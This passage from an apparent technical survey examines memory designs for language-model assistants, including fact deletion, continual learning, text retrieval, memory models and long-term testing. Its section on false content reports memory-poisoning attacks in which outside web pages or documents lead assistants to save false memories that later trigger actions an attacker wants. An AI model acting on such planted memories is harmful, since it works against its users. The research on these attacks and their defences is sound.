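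Gu and colleagues left out editors with an external memory. SERAC and GRACE would first have to match a multiple-choice question, such as "Is Heron due on (a) 14 March or (b) 21 March?", to the stored correction, so a wrong choice could simply mean that the search had failed. As *PRISM Edit* (2026) points out, the behaviour of GRACE and WISE on new inputs depends largely on how well those inputs match what they have stored. Passing an edit test therefore shows that a system returns the fact for questions like those in the test. The test must also include other question formats and the fact's consequences to show whether the system can use the fact more widely.

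### Deleting a fact

Sometimes the user wants a fact removed, not replaced. This is easiest in a growing store, where the system can delete the entry and leave the model unchanged, but it has to find every entry for that fact. If it deletes only the 21 March correction, the older 14 March entry may supply the answer again. Deleting one entry can also undo several edits. In the ZsRE test of Hartvigsen and colleagues, each GRACE entry covered about seven edits on average. If the system had shrunk a neighbouring key's radius to make room for the deleted entry, that radius would also stay small unless the system restored it.

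A separate patch, such as Delta N-gram's, is easy to clear as a whole. EngramEdit's added vectors can also be switched off for one fact at a time. When Cai and colleagues switched off the vectors for one fact, the model lost that fact almost as completely as when they switched off all the added vectors. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen vectors had no effect. However, facts can share vectors, as they can in Delta N-gram.

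In a matrix, all the facts share the same numbers, so there is no entry to delete. Larimar solves this by keeping a second matrix C, the sum of wᵀw over all stored keys. To write a fact or remove one, it computes

C ← C ± wᵀw

M ← M ± C⁻¹wᵀ(z − wM)

with plus signs for writing and minus signs for removal. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that keys and values are single numbers and that the memory has stored the values 3 and 5, both under the key 1. The best fit is their average, so M = 4 and C = 2. Removing the 5 changes C to 1 and M to 4 − (5 − 4) = 3, exactly as if the system had never stored the 5.

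The calculation requires the fact's exact z and w. Larimar can recompute the key from the fact's encoding, but someone has to supply the fact in the same form the system stored. A memory that writes with the delta rule is harder to correct this way, because every later write with an overlapping key also changes what remains of the earlier item. To subtract the Heron date exactly, the system would need a record of those later keys.

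Das and colleagues tested removal with a memory of 512 rows. They stored a set of facts, subtracted one, and wrote the same fact back with the answer "unknown". The table shows how often the system could still recall the removed fact and the others:

| Model and number of facts | CounterFact, removed | CounterFact, others | ZsRE, removed | ZsRE, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 512 facts | 0.1% | 99.7% | 2% | 95% |
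| 1.3 billion parameters, 1,024 facts | 2% | 79% | 3% | 52% |
| 6 billion parameters, 512 facts | 0% | 99.3% | 3% | 86% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1,024 facts | 3% | 71% | 4% | 50% |

On CounterFact, removing one of 512 facts did little harm to the others. The losses with 1,024 facts probably come mostly from overfilling the memory, since accuracy also dropped to 82% in a separate test with 1,024 edits and no removal. The experiment doesn't show how well subtraction works by itself, because writing "unknown" could have hidden the old answer even if part of it was still in the matrix.

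An external memory can only cover up facts that the language model learned in training. Das and colleagues wrote "unknown" to the memory for about 300 facts that the model already knew, then tried to extract each answer with four rewordings and five attempts per rewording. They succeeded for 17.6% of the facts, compared with 29.0% after ROME edited the weights to suppress the answer and 49.3% after MEMIT did. The Heron deadline was never in the weights, so removing every trace of it from the memory would delete it completely.

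## Learning continually in a deployed system

An assistant that works with the Heron team for a year has to handle thousands of statements like the one about the deadline, as well as new jargon, new kinds of document and new tasks. With an external memory, none of this changes the model's weights, but that does not necessarily solve continual learning, since information can also get lost inside the memory.

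*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares what happens when an external store or a network's weights run short of space. Records in an external store compete with one another in the search, or the system drops some of them, but the remaining records stay intact. New training overwrites earlier content in the weights, which is harder to reverse. A fixed-size memory behaves more like the weights, except that the system can clear it.

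The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) distinguishes memory from search and long contexts because memory also requires deciding what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. In most of the systems described so far, training or a simple rule settles these questions in advance.

### What a frozen writer cannot learn

If the networks that write and read stay frozen, the system cannot learn a better way to encode information. Suppose the Heron team stops using dates and gives deadlines as sprint numbers, such as S14. A writer trained on ordinary dates may give S14 and S15 almost the same vector. Storing more deadlines would not help, because only a change to the writer's weights could separate the two. Retraining the writer would fix this, but the old writer's entries might then no longer match the new queries.

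How well a model reads its memory also depends on what its weights have learned. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh et al., 2026) studied language models that combine attention with fixed-size memories like the matrices described earlier. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, answered 30.2% of questions about long texts correctly when it could use both routes to the text, 20.2% when it could use only attention, and 5.1% when it could use only the fixed-size memories. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised attention-only accuracy to 25.0% but left memory-only accuracy at 5.0%. Blocking attention to the earlier text during part of the training forced the model to use its fixed-size memories, and raised average accuracy with both routes open by a further 3.9 percentage points. A deployed model with frozen weights can't improve its reading this way, however much it stores in memory.

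### Facts and skills

Huang and colleagues separate memory for facts from memory for skills, such as routines and workflows. The Heron deadline is a fact, while writing the team's weekly report the way its manager likes is a skill. It is less obvious that an external memory can store skills.

Some skills can be put into words. ReasoningBank, for example, extracts lessons from an agent's past attempts and retrieves them for later tasks. *MemGuard* (2026) tested it on long series of tasks, including web tasks, with one store that grew without being reset. ReasoningBank gradually overtook an agent without a memory, and the paper's own system, which also stores signals from a verifier, increased its lead at the later checkpoints. This is good evidence that stored experience can improve performance, but only for skills that a capable model can carry out after reading the advice.

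Other skills, such as inflecting words in Northern Sami or Navajo, are hard to reduce to advice. Delta N-gram failed to learn these inflections in 35,000 writes. Its writer stores what follows a phrase, which doesn't give the model a rule for words it has not seen.

Using even a single fact can require some skill. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on repeated statements of an invented fact, it often stated the fact but failed to answer the question. Accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when they counted any answer containing the fact as correct. When they trained the model on varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. A memory that stores the sentence about Heron may have the same problem if it was never trained to support questions such as "Can we still add a feature before Heron ships?"

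### Training the weights on each new fact

The most direct alternative is to keep training the model. In the twenty-fact experiment described at the start, the model could answer 46% of questions about earlier facts after training with the best method. O'Neill and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had the new fact in its prompt. Accuracy was 13% when the copy wrote the practice answers and 27% or 31% when the model being trained wrote them, all worse than ordinary training on varied examples. In the other, they kept the adapters for different facts from changing the model in similar directions. This did not clearly improve accuracy on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, which was 46.7% with the constraint and 44.4% without it.

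The original model answered 83.3% of similar questions when the relevant fact was in its prompt, but it had only that fact to read and did not have to search for it.

*Sparse memory fine-tuning*, a method that Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) present in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, changes far fewer weights. They replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by a table of a million rows, found through product keys, and trained the model with it from the start. To learn a new fact, the system updates only the rows that this fact uses much more than ordinary text does. Each row gets the score

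share of accesses in this batch × log [(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

where B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those that use the row. A row that all the background batches use scores zero, even if it accounts for 2% of the accesses. A row with 0.1% of the accesses that only nine background batches use scores about 0.0046. For single facts, the system trained the 500 rows with the highest scores, about half a million numbers, and left everything else fixed.

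Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its F1 score on a different set of questions, NaturalQuestions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. Training all the rows that a fact used, instead of selecting rows by their scores, caused more forgetting. The researchers filled each batch of 64 with paraphrases of the same fact, so a user's single remark would not be enough training data.

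The original method needs a model that already has such a table. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting. In its comparison, full fine-tuning taught the model little and severely reduced its mathematical ability.

### Table updates compared with adapters

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* by Wu compares three ways to train Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven inflection tasks in succession. One trains only the rows of its N-gram table that the task uses. Another keeps training a single low-rank adapter. The last trains a new adapter for each task and merges it into the weights. The table shows the model's state after all seven tasks:

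| | N-gram table | One shared adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in internal vectors, mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Change in internal vectors, code | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Correct answers on the seven tasks, of 448 | 255 | 295 | 309 |
| Average loss on the first six tasks after learning | 7.3 points | 11.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 (71 before) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
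| Code problems solved, of 64 (51 before) | 55 | 52 | 55 |

Wu concludes that a system that learns online should write new knowledge only to the table. Updating the table moved the internal vectors by about 25% during the first task and then hardly any further, because later updates mostly cancelled earlier ones. With the adapters, the change tended to grow, and Wu expects this to eventually weaken the model's general abilities.

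The merged adapters show no such erosion after seven tasks. They learned the most, lost the least, and solved more mathematics and code problems than the original model. Much of the improvement in mathematics came from giving answers in a format that the grading program could read, and formatting probably also explains much of the shared adapter's decline. Still, a model's internal vectors can evidently change a lot without damaging it. Wu's argument depends on what happens over hundreds of tasks, which this experiment did not test. It also used only one task order and one training run.

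With the table, the model lost little on earlier tasks partly because it had learned less to begin with. Right after training on Northern Sami, it answered 13 of 64 questions correctly with the table and 31 or 32 with the adapters. By a more sensitive measure, the prediction error on the right answers, the model forgot as much with the table as with the shared adapter, and about twice as much as with the merged ones. Later tasks rewrite rows that all the tasks share, such as those for the fixed wording of the prompt. The comparison does not separate the effect of where the system writes from the effect of how much it can change, because the adapters had far more trainable parameters.

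Wu also suggests a compromise in which the system writes to the table during use and occasionally, after thorough tests, merges well-established knowledge into the weights offline. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested the combination yet.

### A store that temporarily changes the weights

Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) had already combined an external memory with temporary weight changes in *Memory-Based Parameter Adaptation*. Their system saves past examples with the correct answers. For each new input, it retrieves the most similar examples and uses them to update the last part of the network with a few steps of gradient descent. After answering, it discards the changes so they don't accumulate.

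They trained a small network on 20 versions of an image-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. A few training steps on the retrieved examples recovered tasks the network had forgotten. The method did better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, except when it stored only 100 examples per task. Mi, Lin and Faltings (2021), in *Representation Memorization for Fast Learning New Knowledge without Forgetting*, made such a system learn new classes faster by adding stored vectors directly to the output weights. Both methods search the store and adjust weights for every answer, which would take a lot of computation in a large language model.

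### Keeping the text and searching it

A much simpler option is to keep what the user wrote and search it when a question arrives:

```
Write(store, session):
    split the session into passages
    for each passage:
        compute a search vector
        save the passage, its vector, its date and its source

Read(question, store):
    compute a search vector for the question
    find the passages with the most similar vectors
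    put them in the model's context, with their dates
    generate the answer
```

Some systems compare words instead of vectors, or use both. Either way, the memory grows and its values are text. Anyone with access can read the Heron entry, check who wrote it and when, delete it, or give it to a different model. *Memorilla* (2026), which proposes a latent alternative, acknowledges that text stores preserve sources and exact details, but objects that the model can reason only over the passages the search returns.

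The search is the weak point. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee et al., 2026) added as many irrelevant documents to a collection as it had relevant ones. The accuracy of HippoRAG2, a strong retrieval system that uses a graph of related facts, fell from 62.3% to 56.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, and from 47.3% to 42.2% on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. With exactly the right documents in its context, the same model scored 79.7% and 62.8%, so the system was evidently failing to find text that the model could have used. Retrieval can even make results worse, as BM25 did in the tests of δ-mem.

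Comparisons with latent memory give mixed results. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) compresses each stored item into one vector. When retrieving five items, its method needed 71 tokens of context per question, compared with about 209 for text retrieval, and its accuracy was competitive. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, the 138 tokens saved would cost about a tenth of a cent, so the saving matters mainly for longer passages or very many questions.

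*ElasticMem* (2026) reports that its latent memory did better than text memories. But in one of its benchmarks, the latent methods started from skill descriptions that a Gemini model had written, while the text methods had to build their memories from raw records. In a more controlled comparison, giving the text baseline a larger adapter raised its two scores from 0.650 and 0.420 to 0.682 and 0.449, so any advantage depends partly on how well the developers train the baseline. To address this, Bennett and colleagues fine-tuned some of their text baselines on the same data as their neural memory.

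Stored text tends to do better when the exact wording matters, as it usually does for a deadline and probably did when text retrieval beat MemOnce on LongMemEval. Lee and colleagues found a related pattern inside language models. When the fixed-size memories were cut off from the earlier text, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text, but only 46% on the others. The model thus relied more on attention to individual tokens for exact recall, and more on the fixed-size memories when it had to infer the answer.

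### A separate model as the memory

Quek and colleagues propose MeMo, which stores documents in the weights of a second language model. The main model stays frozen and sends questions to this memory model in ordinary language. Because the two models exchange only text, the main model can be one that its provider offers only as a paid service.

To build the memory, a generator model turns the documents into questions and answers. It extracts facts, combines related ones, rewrites questions that make no sense without the document, and adds questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name. It also writes questions that connect several documents. The memory model then trains on these pairs without seeing the documents. When a user asks something complicated, the main model splits it into simple questions for the memory model, uses the answers to identify the relevant person or thing,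 and then asks for further details. To find out when Anna's project is due, it could ask which project Anna leads, get the answer "Heron", and then ask when Heron is due.

The table compares MeMo, using a 14-billion-parameter memory model, with the best text retrieval system in the same tests. The questions in NarrativeQA are about books and film scripts.

| Main model and source of information | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
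|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, best text retrieval | 56.1% | 21.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MeMo | 54.2% | 26.9% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, exactly the right documents | 79.7% | 51.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, best text retrieval | 66.3% | 26.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MeMo | 66.7% | 53.6% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, exactly the right documents | 88.3% | 60.4% | 73.0% |

MeMo's large advantage on NarrativeQA with Gemini is impressive. The gap on BrowseComp-Plus with the same model is one question out of 300. The irrelevant documents also hardly affected MeMo. But the comparison favours MeMo in two ways. Quek and colleagues report its results from the best training epoch, and its main model could ask a series of questions, while the retrieval systems apparently searched once. A model that could search the text repeatedly might close much of the gap.

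The main difficulty for continual learning is the amount of computation each update takes. The NarrativeQA memory covers only ten books and scripts, which the generator turned into about 1.3 million questions and answers. Training on half of them took about 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 accelerators, not counting the time to generate them. When new documents arrive, the safe procedure is to retrain on everything. Quek and colleagues also tried training a separate memory model on each half and merging the two, which cut total computation by a third. Accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. The merged memory still beat every retrieval system with Gemini. With Qwen, two retrieval systems scored above 20%, although Quek and colleagues write that the merged memory beat them all.

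MeMo therefore protects the main model from forgetting by training the memory model instead, which moves the risk of forgetting there. This may suit a collection of manuals that changes twice a year, but training the memory model just to record that Heron is now due on 21 March would take a lot of computation for one small update.

### Writing, undoing and separating users

The approaches differ a great deal in what one new fact costs and in what happens when it turns out to be wrong:

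| Approach | Writing one fact | Undoing it | Replacing the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters | 24 training steps in the tests of O'Neill and colleagues | Restore earlier weights and lose later facts | Train on all the facts again |
| Text store | Save a passage and compute its search vector | Delete the passage | Keep the store |
| MemOnce | Run the model over a segment | Delete the segment | Retrain the connection and encode the text again |
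| Delta N-gram | Run the model and a small writer over a block | Clear rows, some of which other facts share | Retrain the writer and write the text again |
| MeMo | Generate questions and train the memory model | Train again without the document | Keep the memory model |

When a memory mixes items together, the safest way to undo a bad write is to rebuild the memory from a log of the original text, leaving out the bad passage. Saved copies of the memory make this faster, because the system only has to repeat the writes made after the last good copy. But the service is then storing the text anyway, and the latent memory becomes a faster or more compact way to use it. The log also contains everything a user may later want deleted.

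Giving each user a separate memory is practical only if each memory is small. The text of a 20,000-token conversation takes up roughly 100 KB. A complete set of adapters in Wu's comparison has 2.79 billion parameters, or 5.6 GB at two bytes each, largely because it covers every part of a model with 512 expert networks per layer. A 14-billion-parameter memory model would take up 28 GB per user.

A team may also want a shared memory, so that everyone's assistant knows when Heron is due. A text store can label each entry with its author and the people who may see it. However, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that maintaining a memory can change which information survives, whom it is attributed to, and how it may be used. If the system summarizes Anna's private note about a delay together with the team's schedule, the summary may reveal the note to everyone. A shared matrix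 or a merged set of weights has no separate entries to label.

### False content that stays

A mistake in one session's context normally disappears when the session ends, but a mistake in memory can affect every later session. Attackers can exploit this by planting false memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside material, such as a web page or a document, could make an assistant save a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 saved such memories in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. Newer models may be less susceptible.

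*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that a range of such attacks on two agents had an average success rate of about 50%. Defences designed to stop hidden instructions in a single session did not prevent them, partly because the agents retrieved stored entries without checking where they came from. The attacks are also difficult to test for, since an entry planted in a session that looks harmless can take effect weeks later. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore runs an agent through a sequence of sessions and checks in each one whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

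These attack rates are for assistants that keep readable entries. There are no comparable figures for δ-mem, MemOnce or Delta N-gram, but they are probably vulnerable too. The components that write to their memory are trained to store whatever helps with later answers or predictions, and nothing in this training teaches them to treat a stranger's email differently from the user's own words.

False content is also harder to find in vectors than in text. A user can search a text store for "Heron" and see an entry with the wrong date, but inspecting a latent memory requires a decoder. *NextMem* (2026) trains its latent memories so that a model can decode them back into the original text. However, a correct reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the main model uses the vector in the same way as the decoder. Delta N-gram allows a partial check, because its developers can see which rows a write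 has changed, but not what the numbers in them mean.

### Replacing the backbone

A latent memory is fitted to the model it was trained with, and a provider may replace that model several times a year. When Wu moved the writer of a small Delta N-gram prototype from a base model to a further-trained version of the same model, only about a fifth of the memory's benefit remained. Presumably none would remain if the new model had a different architecture.

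The service would then have to train a new writer and encode the old information again, which is another reason to keep the original text. The amount of training varies widely. According to Wu, a similar system called MemT-1.0 trains between 0.45 and 3.6 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens, 340 times as much text as Delta N-gram's small writer needed. *Memorilla* tries to reduce the problem with a store that does not depend on the language model. A separate component converts the store's contents into input vectors for a particular frozen model. Storing information as text avoids the problem almost entirely, and so does MeMo. When Quek and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemini, they kept the same memory model, and accuracy on NarrativeQA doubled.

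### Testing a memory that has been in use

Companies test a model before they release it, when its memory is empty. In the formulas at the start, this is Read(input, empty memory), while a user who has had the assistant for six months gets Read(input, memory after six months). The weights are the same, but the answers can be quite different. For instance, Metis lost most of its ability to do arithmetic once its memory was full of unrelated text. Each user's memory is also different, so no single test before release can cover them all.

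*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested ten text memory systems as they aged over 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, with questions at ten points between session 8 and session 50. Some further tests continued to 200 sessions. A strong model with the whole history in its context could answer nearly all the questions, so wrong answers mostly pointed to a problem with the memory. The paper concludes that this ageing depends on how an agent and its memory system work together, so testing the two separately is not enough.

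*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether an agent becomes less safe as harmless, routine information builds up in its memory. In a stream of emails, unsafe behaviour increased over time in agents both with and without a memory, because the emails had changed. Tracking behaviour over time therefore could not isolate the effect of memory. Instead, the researchers saved copies of the memory after different amounts of use and tested the agent with each copy in the same situations. The copies were read-only, so one test could not influence the next.

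The same method would work for latent memories. A developer could build them from invented histories of 10, 100 and 1,000 sessions, then ask each copy for the Heron deadline and give it general questions and safety tests. The developer could repeat this whenever the backbone or the writer changes. So far, most tests of latent memories have been much shorter. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that work on existing designs has not considered how they would scale under continual learning. The longest series of writes described here, Delta N-gram's 35,000, consisted of inflection exercises, which are not much like a year of conversations with a user.
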